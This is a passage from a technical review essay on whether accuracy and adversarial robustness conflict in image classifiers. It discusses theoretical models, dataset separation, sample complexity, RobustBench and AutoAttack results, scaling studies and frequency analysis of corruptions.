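The task passes the test for causation for classifiers with standard accuracy above *p*, which is 95% here. Any gain beyond that lowers the cap on robustness, and ordinary training produces a classifier well above 95%. Below 95%, the theorem sets no useful limit, but low accuracy doesn't in itself make a classifier robust. For example, a classifier that averages only 100 of the faint features is right 84% of the time on unaltered inputs and 16% of the time under attack. The robust classifier is robust because of the feature it uses, and stopping the optimization early would not necessarily produce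 a classifier that relies on that feature.

Selectivity is just as clear. The averaging classifier loses almost nothing to random noise of the same size as the attack that defeats it.

In the example, complete protection lowers standard accuracy by about five points. Between 95% and 100% standard accuracy, the theorem's cap on robust accuracy falls by 19 points for each point of standard accuracy gained. This trade-off is steeper than the one in the optimized strip of forest.

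The theorem does not establish conservation, because it covers only one perturbation set. The example shows something similar, though: when a fault reverses the strong feature, the robust classifier's accuracy falls to 5%, while the averaging classifier is unaffected. Testing for conservation properly requires several kinds of perturbation, and researchers have since extended the task to include them.

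### What the result depends on

The conflict depends above all on the robust feature sometimes being wrong. If *p* were 1, that feature alone would give perfect standard and robust accuracy. Making the classifier robust never has to lower standard accuracy by more than 1 − *p*, because the classifier can always use the robust feature alone. With *p* = 0.999, full robustness would lower standard accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

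However, an unreliable robust feature causes a conflict only if the input also contains non-robust features that are right when the robust one is wrong. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes points in two well-separated squares, with labels that match the square only 70% of the time. The best classifier goes by the square and is wrong 30% of the time, but an attacker who cannot move points across the gap cannot cause more errors. Nothing else in the input could correct the existing errors, so maximizing accuracy doesn't make the classifier rely on anything fragile.

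Those features need not be nearly perfect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, call the original task somewhat misleading because its non-robust features are so accurate by themselves. Their variant has seven features that are each right 80% of the time, four of them small enough for an attacker to reverse. A majority vote of all seven is right 96.7% of the time and never under attack, while a vote of the three robust features is right 89.6% of the time in both cases. (Their own figures of 94.4% and 88.0% are too low because they count some errors more than once.)

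The attacker must also be strong enough. If ε were 0.05 instead of 0.2 in the main example, a single classifier could reach 99.9% standard accuracy and 97.9% robust accuracy. Some conflict can remain even with a weak attacker. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* assumes an attacker too weak to cancel the average difference between the classes. For independent features, the most accurate classifier divides each feature's signal by its variance, while the most robust one adds a constant to every variance before dividing. The robust classifier therefore relies less on features with low variance and a small signal. If all the variances are equal, the two classifiers are the same and the conflict disappears.

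The most contested assumption is that the original label remains correct after the attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack changes the true label, as determined by the data distribution. This is usually true in the example. When the strong feature indicates +1 and the attacker has reversed the faint ones, the odds are typically about three million to one that an unaltered input with the same values belongs to class −1. By this standard, the Bayes classifier's answer is correct and the altered input is not a genuine adversarial example. The paper concedes that this argument depends on its definition of an adversarial example.

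Suggala and colleagues propose counting a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human observer, would assign the same class before and after. They prove that there is no trade-off if the reference is a Bayes classifier. But if people can see only the strong feature, the reference is right 95% of the time, the attack doesn't change its answer, and accuracy and robustness conflict again. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something like this may happen with images, where models sometimes beat people, possibly by using brittle patterns that people ignore.

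*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) extends the cap to perturbations that leave the true class unchanged. This cannot be right as stated, because a classifier that was correct on every input would still be correct if an attacker replaced an input with another from the same class.

Under the usual definition of robustness, which keeps an input's original label after it is perturbed, Suggala and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness are compatible if there is a Bayes classifier for which almost no inputs lie within ε of a point where its prediction changes. If no Bayes classifier has this margin, putting enough weight on robustness must reduce accuracy. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, nearly every input lies within ε of such a point. Finding out whether this is also true of photographs requires measurement.

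## Image datasets in which a classifier could be both accurate and robust

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the two classes overlap, so a small change can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Their argument doesn't apply to photographs of cats and dogs if the two classes are further apart than an attacker can move an image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

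### Distances between images of different classes

For each image, they searched the training set for the nearest image with a different label. They measured distance in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Attack size ε |
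|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An attacker can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is 0.062, and the closest pair is more than three times as far apart. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are separated only after a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed.

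Yang and colleagues prove that separation makes accuracy and robustness compatible. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2*r* from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than *r*, it is less than *r* from the cats and more than *r* from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

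This classifier has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for any ε below *r*. It is also smooth, because the distances divided by *r* have a Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input) of 1/*r*. However, "the cats" in this proof are all the cat images that could ever occur, and no one has a complete set of them.

### What a sample reveals about separation

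Yang and colleagues concede that their theorem is about whole classes, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. They argue that closer pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because in high dimensions even overlapping classes can appear well separated in a sample. Suppose we draw 60,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in the version with 900 faint features and ε = 0.2. Two inputs almost always differ by a lot in at least one feature by chance, so the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be about 3.2 apart, or 16 times ε. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair is only seven times ε apart. By this measurement the constructed task looks safer than CIFAR-10, even though no classifier for it can be both accurate and robust.

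Another approach estimates the lowest error that any classifier could have under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derive such limits from the geometry of the classes. Roughly, the method pairs inputs from opposite classes that an attacker could make identical, since every classifier must misclassify one of each pair. According to Yang and colleagues, the estimates for standard datasets are zero at typical attack sizes. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, notes that these estimates are lower than the errors of the best defences. However, an estimate computed from a dataset's own images has the same problem as the distances. The sample of 60,000 would contain no such pairs, so its estimated minimum error would also be zero.

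Human vision provides a better argument that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) assumes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to be robust. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about perturbations too small for people to notice. This shows only that a robust classifier could be as accurate as a person, and models may exceed human accuracy by using fragile patterns, as Tsipras and colleagues suggest.

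### Why training can miss a robust classifier

Proving that a classifier exists doesn't show how to find it from a limited number of examples. When Yang and colleagues applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. It was flexible enough to be robust on images it had seen, but that robustness didn't generalize well to new ones.

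"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output, raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout again improved both for TRADES but slightly lowered robust accuracy for two other methods.

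Ordinary training can also produce a fragile classifier when a robust one would be just as accurate. Frei, Vardi and colleagues prove this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) for two-layer networks and data in well-separated clusters. Of the many networks that fit such data, gradient descent finds one that classifies new examples accurately, but a small shift that depends only on the data distribution can reverse its answers. Making the network bigger doesn't prevent this, although other networks of the same kind withstand much larger shifts. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved a similar result earlier for attacks on the training examples themselves.

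*Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to average the features of many clusters. A simplified example shows how averaging can make a classifier fragile. Suppose there are 100 tight clusters, with centres at the same distance *R* from the origin and at right angles to each other. One accurate classifier adds up an input's similarity to all the centres of one class and subtracts its similarity to all the centres of the other. An attacker can slightly change the input's similarity to every centre at once, and these changes add up, so a total shift of *R*/10 is enough to change the answer. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest centre is just as accurate and withstands shifts of up to 0.7*R*.

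### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a dataset large enough to train an accurate classifier may be too small to train a robust one. Their main data model has two classes with opposite means and normally distributed noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, and a noise standard deviation of 5. The learner doesn't know the signs. A single labelled example is a very noisy guide to any one feature, but a classifier that uses this example as its weights is right about 99.99% of the time, because the errors average out across the features. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.5 can make it wrong almost every time, because noise has made many of the weights large enough to exploit. Averaging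 ten examples reduces that noise and raises robust accuracy to about 99.5%.

Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that one example is enough for 99% standard accuracy with *d* features. Up to a constant factor, ε²√*d* examples are then enough for robustness, and no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d*. In the proof of the lower limit, an attacker shifts each input by the learner's best estimate of the class mean. If the shift is within ε, it removes all the information the examples gave about the difference between the classes.

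Networks trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

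This explains why robust accuracy is low on new images. It doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Raghunathan and colleagues offer an explanation for that drop using linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The true weights make no errors with or without an attack, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle. But there are fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

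Suppose the true weights are 4, 0 and 1, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Training learns the third weight correctly and sets the other two to zero. If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct value of 4, training changes the first two weights to 2 and 2, the smallest weights that fit. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was correct by luck, is now wrong. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, the expected squared error on new inputs rises from 16 to 44 times the first feature's variance.

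Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples that aren't typical of new inputs. The harm to standard accuracy disappears once there are enough examples to determine all the weights. This fits earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, in which the loss of standard accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

Their remedy is robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed as a way to improve robustness. One trains an ordinary model, uses it to label many unlabelled images, and then applies adversarial training to all the images. They prove that, in the regression setting with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model has no higher standard error than the ordinary model and that attacks don't increase its error. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain that labels are only partly necessary because whether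 a model's answer stays the same under attack doesn't depend on the correct answer.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images and an attack with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

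The unlabelled images improved both accuracies of the robust model. They also helped the ordinary model, so the fair comparison is between the two models trained with them. Those models differ by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points for the two trained without the extra images.

More data doesn't always narrow the gap. The proof mentioned earlier is from *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020), which studies models like those of Schmidt and colleagues and also works out when further data begins to shrink the gap. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, the gap first grows and then vanishes with unlimited data if the attacker is weak, but never vanishes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer. It is therefore encouraging that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks over the available range of data, but this doesn't prove that it would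 reach zero.

### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

Nakkiran suggests that current models may be too simple to be robust, however much data they have. Suppose each of 40,000 features is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. The sign of their sum is right over 99.99% of the time, but the sum is typically only 800 from zero. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000. Every classifier that uses a weighted sum of the raw features is vulnerable in this way, but the attack has no effect on a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1.

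Accuracy and robustness conflict for classifiers that only add up some of the features, because using more features makes the sum more reliable on unaltered inputs but more vulnerable to attack. The conflict disappears when the classifier can also round.

Schmidt and colleagues use nearly the same task to study how much data robustness requires. Linear classifiers need many examples to become robust, while a classifier that rounds its inputs needs only one. They tested this on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, and found that adding a layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours don't fall into two groups.

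Rounding adds little complexity, but Nakkiran also constructs a task where a robust classifier must be far more complex than an ordinary one. Each input contains a string of bits and one faint feature that reveals the answer. An ordinary classifier can read the feature, but if an attacker erases it, the classifier has to compute the answer from the bits, and Nakkiran chooses a function that takes exponentially long to compute. The task shows that a robust classifier can exist but take too long to compute its answers, though he notes that such a task is unlikely to occur in nature.

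*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies this objection to the argument of Yang and colleagues. A network of moderate size can be robust on any separated training set. But for some separated classes, low robust error on new inputs requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This is true even when a flat boundary separates the classes, which makes ordinary accuracy easy to achieve. If the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the size grows exponentially with that smaller number. These are worst cases, and photographs may be easier. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) also links robust classification to large models, under different assumptions.

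### How far a robust boundary has to move

Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes. Morris and colleagues, whose bound of order √ε or ε was given earlier, instead assume that inputs occur everywhere and that one class gradually changes into the other.

They define geometric accuracy as the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the Bayes classifier and the most robust classifier assign to the same class. This is the largest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other. If it is small, the classifiers disagree only in a thin band along the boundary.

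This is quite different from the share of correct answers, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the Bayes classifier's region has a sharp corner. Points in the tip are easy to attack because the boundary is close on two sides, so a robust classifier rounds the tip off. Ignoring constant factors, removing a tip of length *r* prevents attacks on a share ε*r* of inputs. It lowers standard accuracy by *r*³, because the tip has an area of *r*² and the gap between the two classes' probabilities there is only about *r*. The best compromise is *r* near √ε. With ε = 0.01, the two classifiers' regions differ by a distance of 0.1, but the robust classifier loses only about 0.1 percentage points of standard accuracy.

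Conversely, a small Hausdorff distance can allow a large loss of accuracy if most inputs lie close to the boundary, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. A thin band around the boundary can then contain most of the data.

The bound is also weak in high dimensions. For smooth boundaries, its constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, all else equal. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the dimension times ε is about 96, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Unless the other constants are tiny, the bound doesn't restrict where the boundary can be, so it doesn't show that the conflict is small at the attack sizes researchers use.

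### Is the conflict inherent?

The evidence that real images of different classes are separated is too weak to rule out an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. The evidence for such a conflict is no stronger, because the drop in standard accuracy has several other possible explanations, some of which are supported by experiments.

Dropout and unlabelled images each raised both standard and robust accuracy, so at least part of the earlier loss in standard accuracy wasn't necessary for robustness. The remaining 4.6-point loss could come from too little data, too simple a model, a poor training method or the images themselves.

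Higher accuracy need not cause fragility. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, going from one training example to ten improves both accuracy and robustness. Nakkiran's sums of features behave more like the optimized forest, in that better accuracy brings more fragility as long as the type of classifier is fixed. Limited model complexity may then play the same role as the forest's limited supply of firebreaks. The fragility of these sums is also selective, since they withstand random noise of the same size as the attack that defeats them. None of these studies tests conservation, which would require measuring how robustness to one kind of disturbance affects robustness to others.

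Training methods can still be improved. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined CIFAR-10 training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation could change the network's answer. Weakening the attacks on these images during adversarial training hardly affected the network's final robustness and, at a suitable attack strength, improved its standard accuracy.

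## What robust image classifiers lose in accuracy

The experiments with dropout and unlabelled images each compared only a few networks. For CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists 98 robust classifiers published since 2018, with their accuracy on standard images and under a common set of attacks. These entries show how much standard accuracy robust classifiers lose and whether that loss has changed over time.

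### Why RobustBench uses a fixed set of attacks

Early papers often overstated how robust their models were. PGD follows the gradient of a network's loss, so it fails when a defence makes the gradient useless, even if the network still has plenty of adversarial examples. Rounding the input or adding randomness inside the network can do this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Against a defence that rounds its inputs, for example, they kept the rounding when computing the network's answer but used a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The other two defences, which they did not break, were both forms of adversarial training.

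*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification, and the fourth is a random search that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Any single attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.7% accuracy against PGD with the usual loss but 40.2% against the full set.

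Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models without random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Overstated robustness can make the trade-off with accuracy seem to disappear. One CIFAR-10 model had 90.3% standard accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, which would have put it far ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network on both measures. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.5%, below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

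*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model. It ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy any attack has produced. It excludes randomized models, models that run an optimization for each input, and models whose gradients are generally zero. The last rule excludes classifiers that round their inputs, like the one that solves Nakkiran's constructed task, although Croce and colleagues knew of no such model with competitive robustness.

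AutoAttack also prints a warning if the random search finds noticeably more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks do, because an attack with less information shouldn't do better. A model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted this rule. It scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% once the random search had 30 attempts instead of one.

### Buying robustness with accuracy

A researcher can choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. One is its ordinary error. The other, the boundary error, is the share of images that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

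$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\Big].$$

Here *f*_θ(*x*) is the network's output for image *x*. The first term compares this output with the correct label, as in ordinary training. The second compares it with the output for the worst altered image *x*′, so it penalizes any change in the output, whether or not the original answer was right. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. If β is too large, the network can keep the total loss low by giving nearly the same output for every image, which is stable but useless for classification.

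Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first step down the table raises robustness by 11 points and lowers standard accuracy by less than two. The last step raises robustness by only 2.4 points and lowers standard accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST, where the task is easier and the attack was weak, going from the smallest weight to the largest reduced standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

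With the network and data fixed, making a model more robust lowers its standard accuracy, and each further gain in robustness lowers it by more. The curve in the table is an example of a frontier, a set of models that no other model beats on both standard and robust accuracy. This frontier is for one small network, and other networks may do better on CIFAR-10.

### How the CIFAR-10 frontier moved

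These entries from RobustBench show the main advances. All are for ℓ∞ attacks with ε of 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Year | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
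| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.8% | 0.0% |

TRADES gained robustness at the expense of accuracy. Every later row improves on the one above it in both columns.

Some entries allow fairly well-controlled comparisons. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained the same large architecture with and without extra images. The extra images raised standard accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks of different sizes with 100 million images from a generative model. The largest network's robust accuracy was 7.6 points higher than the smallest's, and its standard accuracy was 1.4 points higher.

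The quality of generated images seems to matter as well. The 2023 network in the table used half as many generated images as the 2021 network, with the same architecture, and scored 4.5 points higher on both measures. Other details of training may account for some of the improvement.

A different approach, MixedNUTS (2024), mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. It reaches 95.2% standard accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. That is two points more standard accuracy and one point less robust accuracy than the 2023 entry, which has the same architecture as MixedNUTS's robust network.

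### The scaling study and its human comparison

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know whether scale alone could make a CIFAR-10 classifier fully robust. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For a perfect image generator, their main formula for the resulting loss is

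$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. (This β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES.) Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects *E*. With poorer images, *E* is larger.

The fit showed that the previous record holder's network was too large for its amount of data. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size gained almost a percentage point of robust accuracy. The new record took more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The model only sorts tiny images into ten classes, but by the usual rule of thumb, this is a few percent of the computation used to train the seven-billion-parameter Llama language model.

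According to the fit, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The estimate extrapolates over some nine orders of magnitude, so the exact number is very uncertain, but it suggests that scaling up the methods of 2024 was not a practical way to reach that accuracy.

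To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. They averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The team used these answers and those of the AI model GPT-4 to judge 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. An attacked image of a horse, for example, might look like another animal.

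This is a small study by people who knew the subject, and 90.5% does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network rather than the people. The attack also did not cause all their errors, since the reported drop between clean and attacked images implies that they misread more than a tenth of these images before alteration.

Still, the invalid images weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes are too far apart for an attacker to confuse, because an altered image can look like a deer without being close to any deer in the dataset. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that the attacks used in training can produce invalid images too. Adversarial training would then penalize a network for classifying those images as a person would, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

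Applying an add-on called MeanSparse to the record network raised its score under AutoAttack to 75.3%. An attack adapted to the add-on lowered the score to 73.1%, so RobustBench ranks the combination second, behind the original network. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024.

### The loss compared with ordinary networks

The leaderboard says little about what its models would have achieved with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up ordinary accuracies for comparison with 186 robust models from RobustBench. For 90 of them, a published figure existed for the same architecture:

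| Benchmark | Models with an exact match | Mean loss of standard accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 8.5 points | −0.4 to 20.5 |

The negative number means that one robust ImageNet model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Many of Bunzel's ImageNet baselines are networks trained with their original recipes rather than later, better ones, so this model may not be more accurate than a well-trained ordinary network.

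The paper emphasizes a different comparison, with the most accurate ordinary model of any kind. The mean losses are then much larger, at 12.0 points for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 29.5 for CIFAR-100 and 17.9 for ImageNet. These figures exaggerate how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models have better architectures and far more training data. Most of the robust CIFAR models are variants of older networks that would not reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training either. Restricting the comparison to models without extra data should help, but the source's labels are unreliable. The best ImageNet model labeled "without extra data" is CoCa, which its developers pretrained on billions of images.

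Bunzel also used approximate matches, substituting a related architecture when no one had published an ordinary accuracy for the original. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the stated loss of 20.2 points implies a baseline of 95.34%, the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The average CIFAR-100 loss with these approximate matches included, 17.5 points, is therefore too high.

The exact matches are also biased. They include weak early models, which makes the average accuracy loss larger than current methods require. But many robust CIFAR models were trained on extra or generated images and their ordinary counterparts were not, which makes the loss look smaller.

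The MeanSparse network has the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy before the adapted attack. (Some figure captions in the MeanSparse paper give much lower accuracies, but its tables agree with the leaderboard.) There is no exactly matching network with ordinary training to compare it with. Its standard accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only about two and a half points below the 96.0% that a smaller network of the same family reaches with ordinary training.

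### Eighteen ordinary networks

In an earlier study, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) examined whether accuracy makes ordinary networks fragile, which is closer to the claim that optimization causes fragility. They attacked 18 ImageNet models, none of them adversarially trained, and measured how much they had to change an image to make each model give a specific wrong answer chosen at random.

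AlexNet, a network from 2012 with 56.9% accuracy, needed the largest changes. NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, needed some of the smallest. For six models on the frontier, the required ℓ∞ change fell in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate:

$$\text{change} = 0.029\,\ln(\text{error}) + 0.062.$$

This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Su and colleagues concluded that pursuing accuracy alone may sacrifice robustness.

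The fitted line is weaker evidence than it seems. Models on a frontier always show a trade-off, because the frontier excludes any model that is both less accurate and less robust than another. Off the frontier, a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most fragile models, although it was barely more accurate than AlexNet. Within three families of networks, the deeper versions were generally more accurate and also slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Su and colleagues found that architecture mattered more for robustness than size did. AlexNet's relative robustness may therefore come from its design and not from its low accuracy.

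The differences are also small compared with the gains from adversarial training. The attacks succeeded almost every time on all 18 models. By 2024, the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison had 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255. Its standard accuracy was 78.8%, higher than that of 15 of the 18 ordinary networks, so low standard accuracy is clearly not what makes a model robust.

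### How the price depends on data and compute

For accuracy and robustness to trade off, making a model more robust must lower its performance under expected conditions. The TRADES results show that it does for a fixed network and training set, but the size of the drop has changed as data and computing power have grown.

Standard accuracy alone understates the improvement, because researchers have used much of that improvement to gain robustness. A better comparison holds robustness roughly constant. Among RobustBench entries with a robust accuracy of at least 59%, the highest standard accuracy was 89.7% in 2019, 91.1% in 2020, 93.7% in 2021 and 95.2% in 2024. The 2024 entry is a combined model, and its standard accuracy is slightly above that of the leaderboard's own ordinary network but more than four points below that of the best ordinary model.

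The trend is similar on ImageNet. Between 2019 and 2024, the average standard accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6% to 77.4%, while the best accuracy among ordinary models rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. Better architectures help both kinds of model, but the gap still shrank from 25 points to under 14.

Much of the early loss in accuracy was therefore not necessary for robustness. The networks of 2018 were far from the optimum at which any further gain in robustness must reduce accuracy. Training larger networks on more data provided additional protection.

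It is unclear whether the loss would reach zero. The right comparison for the 2024 record is the same network with ordinary training on the same 300 million generated images, but no one seems to have published that result. Losses on CIFAR-100 are still large, which fits the idea that robustness requires many examples of each class.

The improvement is also available only to those who can afford the computing power and generated images. In 2026, Wang and colleagues and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still treated the trade-off as an open problem. The sparse fine-tuning experiments used a single graphics card to adversarially train a transformer on CIFAR-10, after ordinary pretraining on ImageNet but without millions of generated images. The transformer reached 85.0% standard accuracy and 43.6% under a 20-step attack, no better than Mądry and colleagues' network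 from eight years earlier.

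## Whether robustness to one disturbance is paid for in another

The fourth test, conservation, is whether a network that becomes more robust to one disturbance becomes less robust to another, as a feedback loop does across frequencies. The best-known evidence from image classifiers also concerns frequencies, but in space rather than time. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why networks trained to withstand noise did worse on foggy images.

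### Sorting disturbances by frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each made of parallel light and dark stripes. Wide stripes have a low spatial frequency and produce gradual changes in brightness, while narrow stripes have a high frequency and produce edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. To characterize a corruption, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original image from the corrupted one, transformed the difference, and averaged the strengths over many images.

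Photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to a photograph it mainly disturbs the high ones. Blur also mainly affects high frequencies, because it removes fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect low frequencies.

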